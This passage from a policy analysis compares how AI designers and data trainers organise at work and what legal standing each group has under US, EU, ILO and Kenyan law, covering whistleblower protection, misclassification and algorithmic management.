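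Sum and colleagues interviewed 44 American organisers at 28 workplaces. Some had won higher salaries, better healthcare, job security or limits on intrusive monitoring. A group of platform workers got their suspended accounts back through publicity on social media. Other organisers lost their unions. At one company, managers offered everyone money to leave, and most staff accepted, including the remaining organisers. Elsewhere, a buyer acquired a company in a way that let it treat the staff as new hires and ignore their union. Several organisers described burnout, and one compared losing a campaign and then a job to heartbreak.

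Most of the interviewees were full-time employees; only two organisers came from platform companies and three from subcontractors. One data worker's story still matters, because few trainers in Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's list claimed a say over the product of their labour. The worker believed their labels had helped develop weapons used in Gaza, and said, "I should be allowed to take my data back." No company had asked for their consent, and they knew no way to withdraw the data.

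### Retaliation, secrecy or replacement?

| Action | Main demand | Result | Cost or later loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff against Maven, 2018 | End the contract and never build technology for war | No renewal, and a promise about weapons | Resignations; Google dropped the promise in 2025 |
| Google staff for Gebru, 2020 | Her return and new management | An apology and new procedures | Google fired the team's other leader |
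| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | American support for tools to pace AI research | Support from company leaders | Little apparent risk |
| Mechanical Turk workers | Fairer treatment by clients | Reviews and voluntary guidelines | Unpaid time |
| Appen's raters, 2022–23 | Google's minimum pay and benefits | A raise | Google ended Appen's contracts in 2024 |
| GlobalLogic's raters, 2025 | Fairer pay and job security | More union members | Three firings, then layoffs |
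| Meta staff, 2026 | An end to the recording of their computer use | Pauses of up to 30 minutes | Fear of reprisals |

Retaliation cannot explain the whole difference between the groups, because designers suffer it too. OnLabor reports that the acting head of the American labour board said Google had "arguably violated" the law by firing three employees who had campaigned against its work for the border agency. Engineers whose visas are tied to their employer may have to leave the country if they are fired. Retaliation can also backfire, as it did when GlobalLogic fired Levario. Retaliation probably harms trainers more, because they have less money to live on while they look for another job.

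DeepMind's contracts forbade researchers from ever criticising the company, yet those researchers still organised, so secrecy clauses do not separate the groups neatly either. After Sofia Liguori, who had resigned over military work, made the clause public, the company began looking at how to amend it. The researchers knew their employer and one another, unlike a labeller who works alone for an unnamed client, so isolation may matter more than the threat of punishment for speaking. GlobalLogic's raters knew that they worked on Google's AI and could talk online, and they organised until the company restricted the channels.

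Ease of replacement fits more of the cases. DeepMind fears losing its researchers and has had no layoffs in years, while Google could drop Appen with about two months' notice. Designers also do badly when a company no longer needs them. In April 2026, more than 600 laid-off Oracle workers signed a letter asking for better severance. Oracle said it would accept only individual letters, and when the workers sent those, nothing happened. Bansal reports that technology companies had laid off nearly 400,000 people since the start of 2025. In July, more than 4,500 Google workers petitioned for protection against layoffs, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026), so even at Google many no longer felt hard to replace.

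The Appen raters do not fit this explanation well, because they were easy to replace and still got a raise. Publicity may have helped, and the raise was cheap for a company of Google's size. Other trainers may find publicity harder to get. FASPE (2023) modelled how many comments collective actions received on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Actions by workers in precarious jobs received far fewer, even after controlling for whether the action took place in the United States and whether it involved one of the largest technology companies. Programmers may prefer to discuss other programmers, but trainers would need the support of these colleagues.

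These explanations are hard to test separately because they usually occur together. A typical labeller is easy to replace, bound by a secrecy clause, poorly paid and employed by a supplier. The demands also differ, because cancelling a $9 million contract and giving thousands of people sick pay cost a company different amounts. Comparing Google's own staff in 2018 and 2024 removes some of these differences, because both groups opposed a government contract and many did similar jobs. But by 2024 Google was more willing to fire protesters, layoffs had made jobs scarcer, and the protesters had occupied offices, while most of those in 2018 had signed a petition. Any of these changes could explain the worse result.

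## What standing does the law give each group?

Google's employees could not enforce its promise about weapons, but some recent laws give AI workers enforceable rights, such as the right to report a danger without losing their jobs or to learn why software closed their accounts. None of these laws mentions designers or trainers. A person's rights under them depend on whether they are an employee, which company employs them and where they work.

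### Reporting a dangerous model in California

*California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent the report. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

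SB 53 defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a deadly loss of control over a model and a theft of its weights that leads to injury or financial loss. The definition does not mention contractors, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that they are not covered. LawAI considers this a serious gap because AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour.

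It is also unclear which engineers qualify, and the courts may have to decide. LawAI points out that anyone who works on information security might qualify, since they help prevent the theft of model weights. On a narrower reading, only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks would.

The risk must also be catastrophic, which requires that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. In addition, the model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. LawAI notes that a model that threatened hundreds of people separately, at different times, might not meet the single-incident requirement.

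California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who do not qualify for the special protection when they report suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 expands what they can report by placing new legal duties on companies. For example, a programmer on an unrelated team could report that the company had published a misleading statement about catastrophic risks.

A rater with a permanent job at GlobalLogic would not get the special protection, because it binds the company that trains the model, not its suppliers. If the rater worked in California, the general law would still apply, but only to reports of lawbreaking.

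SB 53 would not have helped most of the designers who protested at Google either. The engineers who opposed Project Maven objected to lawful military work, and the act excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Timnit Gebru's dispute was about a research paper. The act protects a few designers who know about a possible disaster, but not those who think their employer is misusing a working product.

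Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report risks anonymously within the company. They must update the employee who made the report every month on the investigation, and share the reports with directors and senior officers every quarter. This resembles the channels for dissent that Dobbe and colleagues proposed, but the company only has to respond to the employee and doesn't have to change the model.

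LawAI reports that the maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000, compared with $1 million for other violations of the act. A company that barely met the revenue threshold would take in $10,000 in about ten minutes. The threat of a lawsuit may be a better deterrent, because an employee has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished the employee anyway.

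### New York and the federal bill

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as the law firm Davis Polk notes, has no whistleblower protections. An earlier version protected contractors and subcontractors as well as employees, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. Cooley says amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 removed that section, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* attributes the removal to an earlier amendment.

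New York's general whistleblower law still protects AI workers. According to LawAI, it covers contractors and applies to a significant danger to even one person. A contracted rater who reports that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may therefore be better protected in New York than in California, although only California's AI law has a section on whistleblowers.

A bill in Congress would protect contractors nationwide. Three senators from each party introduced the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and it applies to any business that pays them for work, including a subcontractor. They could report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number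 of deaths required.

Someone fired for making a report could get their job back, with double the wages they had missed. The company could not block the claim with an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

A contracted rater would clearly qualify. A driver might too, because the bill covers the use of AI as well as its development. But it excludes common commercial products that contain AI, and gives a map navigation system as an example. If an American courier reported an app for sending people the wrong way down one-way streets, the software could fall outside the bill's definition of AI.

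The bill is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. AIWI, which campaigns for AI whistleblowers, wants to widen the bill to protect people who refuse an order they reasonably believe would violate federal law or a state's AI law. Even that change would not help an engineer who objected to a lawful military contract.

### Reporting under EU law

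European whistleblower rules distinguish much less between employees and contractors. Since August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It protects employees, self-employed people, former workers and job applicants. It also protects people who work under the supervision of a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. LawAI adds that the directive, unlike SB 53, extends to family members, which could matter to couples who both work in AI.

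The directive therefore gives trainers the same right to report as designers. A moderator in Berlin who works for an outsourcing firm, for example, can report a client's breach of the AI Act on much the same terms as the client's own engineers. The moderator needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. That is harder for a labeller who doesn't know the client's name or what the data is for, so secrecy may leave trainers with less to report than designers.

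### Misclassification and the Platform Work Directive

A company misclassifies workers when it treats them as self-employed although they work under its control like employees. This can save it the cost of a minimum wage, sick pay, holidays and social insurance. Courts look at how the work is done, because a contract may wrongly call a courier an "independent partner". In 2020, Spain's Supreme Court ruled that couriers for the delivery company Glovo were employees. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that the Spanish authorities are seeking about €450 million from the company in contributions and fines.

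Employee status can make a large difference to pay. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux. After paying their own costs, these workers made under €4 an hour, while the legal minimum was roughly three times as much. If they became employees and worked the same hours, their hourly pay would roughly triple. The platforms might respond by hiring fewer couriers or offering shorter shifts.

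The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, makes employee status easier to prove. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, national law must presume that the person is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Each country still applies its own understanding of direction and control, so the same driver could be an employee in one and self-employed in another. For contracts already in force on 2 December 2026, the presumption covers only work from that date.

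The number of people who could benefit is uncertain. Simet and Bacciarelli cite the EU's figures of 43 million platform workers, a fifth of them misclassified, or 8.6 million people. The survey by Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues implies that only about 5.8 million people earn any income from platforms. If a fifth of them were misclassified, that would be about 1.2 million people.

The directive's rules on algorithmic management apply however this dispute is settled, because they also cover people who are genuinely self-employed. Platforms must tell workers what their automated systems monitor and which decisions the systems make or support. They must also disclose the main factors in those decisions, how much each counts, and how a worker's behaviour affects the outcome. In an EU country that had adopted these rules, the British drivers who wondered whether refusing a job would bring them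 less work could have asked Uber under the directive.

Only a human may suspend a worker or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons. The people who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and platforms may not dismiss them for doing so. In the Amsterdam "robo-firing" case, Uber could not show that its reviewers had much influence, and these rules address that weakness. They still allow software to recommend a dismissal.

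Mistaken suspensions appear to be common, at least in the United States. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch report that nearly a third of the platform workers the organization surveyed in Texas had lost access to an account through an algorithm at least once. Nearly half of those workers, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing.

The directive also bans some uses of data. A platform may not use its automated systems to process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, to collect data while they are off duty, or to predict whether they will join a union or go on strike. It may not identify someone by comparing their face with a database of faces. Uber's selfie check compares a driver with the driver's own photograph, so it probably remains lawful.

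### Who can use the directive now?

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian account of EUobserver's reporting. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that gave platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of the requirements. Simet and Bacciarelli write that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft.

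An EU directive generally does not bind private companies until a country turns it into national law, so a driver in Milan can use the new rules against a platform, while a driver in Berlin must mostly rely on older ones. The older rules can still be powerful. In August 2026, before the directive's deadline, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems.

The European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", as The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can also take them to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in adopting the whistleblower directive. But unions fear some governments will use the process of implementing the gig work directive to weaken existing labour law, according to Stawiska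 (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*.

### Does the directive cover data labellers?

The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers online work as well as work on the road. Its preamble describes platforms that split work into small tasks for a large crowd, and gives "tagging" as an example. To be covered, a platform must organise the work and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. The French workers who tagged CVs for a few cents would be covered if their platform did this. So would a lawyer in Rome who wrote test questions for an AI model while similar software timed the work, however high the fee.

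Workers who get their tasks through an intermediary must have the same protection as those who deal with the platform directly. This could help labellers at the bottom of a chain of suppliers. Moderators who work in an outsourcing firm's office under a human supervisor are probably not platform workers, but they already have ordinary labour rights as employees.

The directive applies only to work done in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. If a labeller in Lyon and another in Madagascar corrected the same scanned invoices for the same French client, only the one in Lyon could rely on the directive.

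Labellers also have a limited right to information. They are entitled to know why a platform refused to pay for a task or suspended their account, because software made or supported the decision. The directive's rules on algorithmic management do not entitle them to know whose model they are training or what the client will use it for. The directive therefore supports their subjection claim, but does not help a labeller who wants a say over the finished product.

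### The AI Act's duty to inform workers

Employers use software to manage many people who do not work through platforms, such as warehouse staff. The AI Act gives these workers a weaker right. An employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives before it uses a "high-risk" AI system in the workplace. High-risk systems include those that evaluate performance, influence promotion or dismissal, or allocate tasks according to a worker's behaviour or character.

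Employers do not have to comply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duty will then require an employer to tell workers about the system, but not to ask whether they want it. It falls only on employers, so a platform may not owe it to a driver who is truly self-employed. The Platform Work Directive covers such drivers, but it gives warehouse workers no equivalent right to an explanation of how their scheduling software works.

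### A worldwide standard for platform work

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions all vote, adopted the first global treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. The vote was 406 to 8, with 38 abstentions. Littler, an employment law firm, reports that the United States voted against the treaty.

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) defines a digital platform worker as someone whom a company employs or engages, for pay, to provide a service that a digital labour platform organises or facilitates. The definition applies whatever the person's employment status, and whether the work is online or in a particular place. OnLabor considers this the convention's main strength, because a company cannot escape the convention entirely by calling its workers self-employed. Digital Watch's *ILO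 adopts historic rules for app-based workers* lists data work among the kinds of work the convention covers.

Some of its protections still depend on employment status. Workers in an employment relationship must receive at least the minimum wage where one exists, but governments need only consider extending that minimum to the self-employed. A government may also exclude "limited categories" of workers or platforms if covering them would cause substantial problems.

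The convention requires less than the EU does on algorithmic management. Before workers start, platforms must tell them that automated systems will monitor them or generate decisions about their work. Workers can ask for a written explanation of a significant decision that harms them, and for a review if the platform withholds pay or closes their account. The platform must have "appropriate human involvement", which is vaguer than the EU's rule that a human must make the decision to close an account.

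No worker can rely on the treaty yet. Eurofound (2026), an EU agency that studies working conditions, notes that the treaty binds only countries that ratify it. It will come into force a year after two countries ratify it, so not before June 2027. Each of these governments must apply it to people who work in its territory, so labellers in Nairobi depend mainly on Kenya's decision. Ratification by the United States or France would not by itself cover them.

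The treaty would also exclude many Kenyan labellers even if Kenya ratified it, because it defines a platform partly by its use of automated decision-making. A company that employs labellers in an office and assigns their work through human team leaders may not meet that definition.

### American lawsuits by data workers

American data workers have used employment law to challenge their status. In December 2024 and January 2025, workers brought three lawsuits against Scale AI in California. In two, they accused it of misclassifying employees as contractors and underpaying them, and in the third they alleged psychological harm from disturbing material. In May 2025, a worker brought a misclassification case against Surge AI, another data company. Filing these complaints did not establish that either company had broken the law.

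California's test for employee status seems to favour the workers. To treat someone as a contractor, a company must show that the person is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade in the same kind of work. The second condition is difficult for a data company to meet, because it sells the labelled data that the workers produce.

Drivers in California cannot rely on this test in the same way. Proposition 22, which voters approved in 2020 and the state's Supreme Court upheld in 2024, lets ride-hailing and delivery companies treat drivers as contractors under certain conditions. A labeller in California may therefore have a better claim to employee status than an Uber driver, whereas the EU's presumption applies to both.

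Workers who win such a case could receive back pay and a minimum wage, but no say over the model. They could also gain other rights. Employees in California can use the general whistleblower law, and LawAI suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to treat them as employees. If that company were a frontier developer and their job was to test for catastrophic risks, they could then qualify for SB 53's special protection.

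### The Kenyan cases against Meta

In Kenya, moderators have tried to hold the client responsible as well as the supplier. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in 2022. He said the work had traumatised him and that he had lost his job for trying to organise his colleagues. In 2023, more than 180 other moderators sued after Sama stopped moderating for Facebook and laid them off. They said Majorel, the next contractor, had refused to hire them.

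Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was a foreign company and did not employ the moderators. Kenya's employment court disagreed, and in a provisional ruling in June 2023 it treated Meta as the moderators' real employer. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to continue. These rulings let the moderators sue Meta in Kenya but did not decide whether Meta had wronged them.

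The provisional ruling still matters to other trainers because the court considered who controlled the work, not just who had signed the contract. The moderators applied Meta's rules to posts on Meta's platform. If the same reasoning applied to data labelling, an AI laboratory that wrote detailed instructions for a supplier's staff might also owe them an employer's duties. But the moderators knew they were working for Facebook, while a labeller on a project with a code name may not know whom to sue.

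A third case shows that people can challenge Meta in Kenya without having worked on its systems. In April 2025, the High Court agreed to hear claims that Facebook's algorithms had promoted posts inciting violence during the war in northern Ethiopia. One of the people suing is Abrham Meareg, whose father was murdered after posts about him appeared on Facebook. His claim rests on how the system affected his family, and the all-affected principle similarly gives people a say in what affects them.

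### What can a union bargain over?

American labour law protects most private-sector employees' right to form a union, and requires employers to bargain with the union over pay, hours and working conditions. The law excludes independent contractors and supervisors. A laboratory engineer can usually join a union, but a self-employed rater does not have that right, and one misclassified as self-employed may first have to prove employee status.

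Employers generally do not have to bargain over which products to make or which customers to serve. A union at Meta would therefore have a better case for demanding talks about recording employees' keystrokes, which affects working conditions, than about a military contract. Google DeepMind's managers make a similar argument in Britain about ethical objections to projects.

Trainers at a supplier may also find that the client refuses to negotiate. In January 2024, the American labour board found that Google had illegally refused to bargain with YouTube Music workers hired through the outsourcing company Cognizant. Google appealed, but before the court ruled, its contract with Cognizant ended and the workers stopped working on YouTube Music. The court dismissed the case as moot in January 2025.

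In the EU, platform workers' representatives have rights that apply specifically to software. Platforms must give them detailed information before introducing a system or using one to change working conditions. Platforms must also seek workers' views when assessing a system's risks to personal data, and involve representatives in evaluating its effects at least every two years. Simet and Bacciarelli add that platforms must consult representatives before changing their systems and give workers a private channel for organising.

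Consultation could reveal problems that an individual worker would struggle to prove, though it does not give workers a veto. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's software had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. A rider might have noticed only that good shifts had become scarce, but representatives who knew how the software ranked riders could have objected before anyone lost work.

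### Four people under these laws

The table assumes that the engineer is an employee who assesses catastrophic risks, the rater is genuinely self-employed, and the labeller is employed by a supplier in Nairobi.

| Person | Right to report a dangerous AI system | Rights at work |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory engineer in California | SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic risks, and general law protects reports of lawbreaking | Can usually join a union and bargain over working conditions |
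| Contracted rater in the United States | None under SB 53; New York's general law may help, and the federal bill has not passed | No legal right to bargain collectively |
| Labeller in Kenya | American AI laws offer no clear protection | Kenyan employment law, and possibly a claim against the foreign client |
| Driver in the EU | The whistleblower directive protects reports of breaches of the AI Act | An explanation and a human decision on suspension, where national law includes the new directive |

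In the United States, laws specifically about AI risk mainly protect designers. SB 53 protects employees who work on preventing disasters at a few large developers, which leaves out most of the people who rate those developers' models, because they work for someone else. The federal bill would change this, because it has included contractors from the start. In the EU, both groups can report breaches of the AI Act, so the pattern comes from how legislators define a whistleblower, not from anything about AI risk itself.

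Labour law does more for trainers, but mainly for those whose work is controlled by software. A driver in Italy can now demand an explanation of the dispatch system, which is more than most designers can legally demand about the models they build. The engineer in the table has SB 53's protection and an employee's right to bargain, but the contracted rater has neither. For these two, legal standing depends more on employment status than on whether they design or train AI.

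None of these laws gives either group a say on the grounds that their work made the system. The new ILO treaty comes closest, since it lets platform workers ask for their personal data to be erased. That might cover a recording of a worker's voice, but probably not the outline of a building on a satellite image. It would therefore be of little use to the data worker who wanted to take back their labels, believing they had helped develop weapons.
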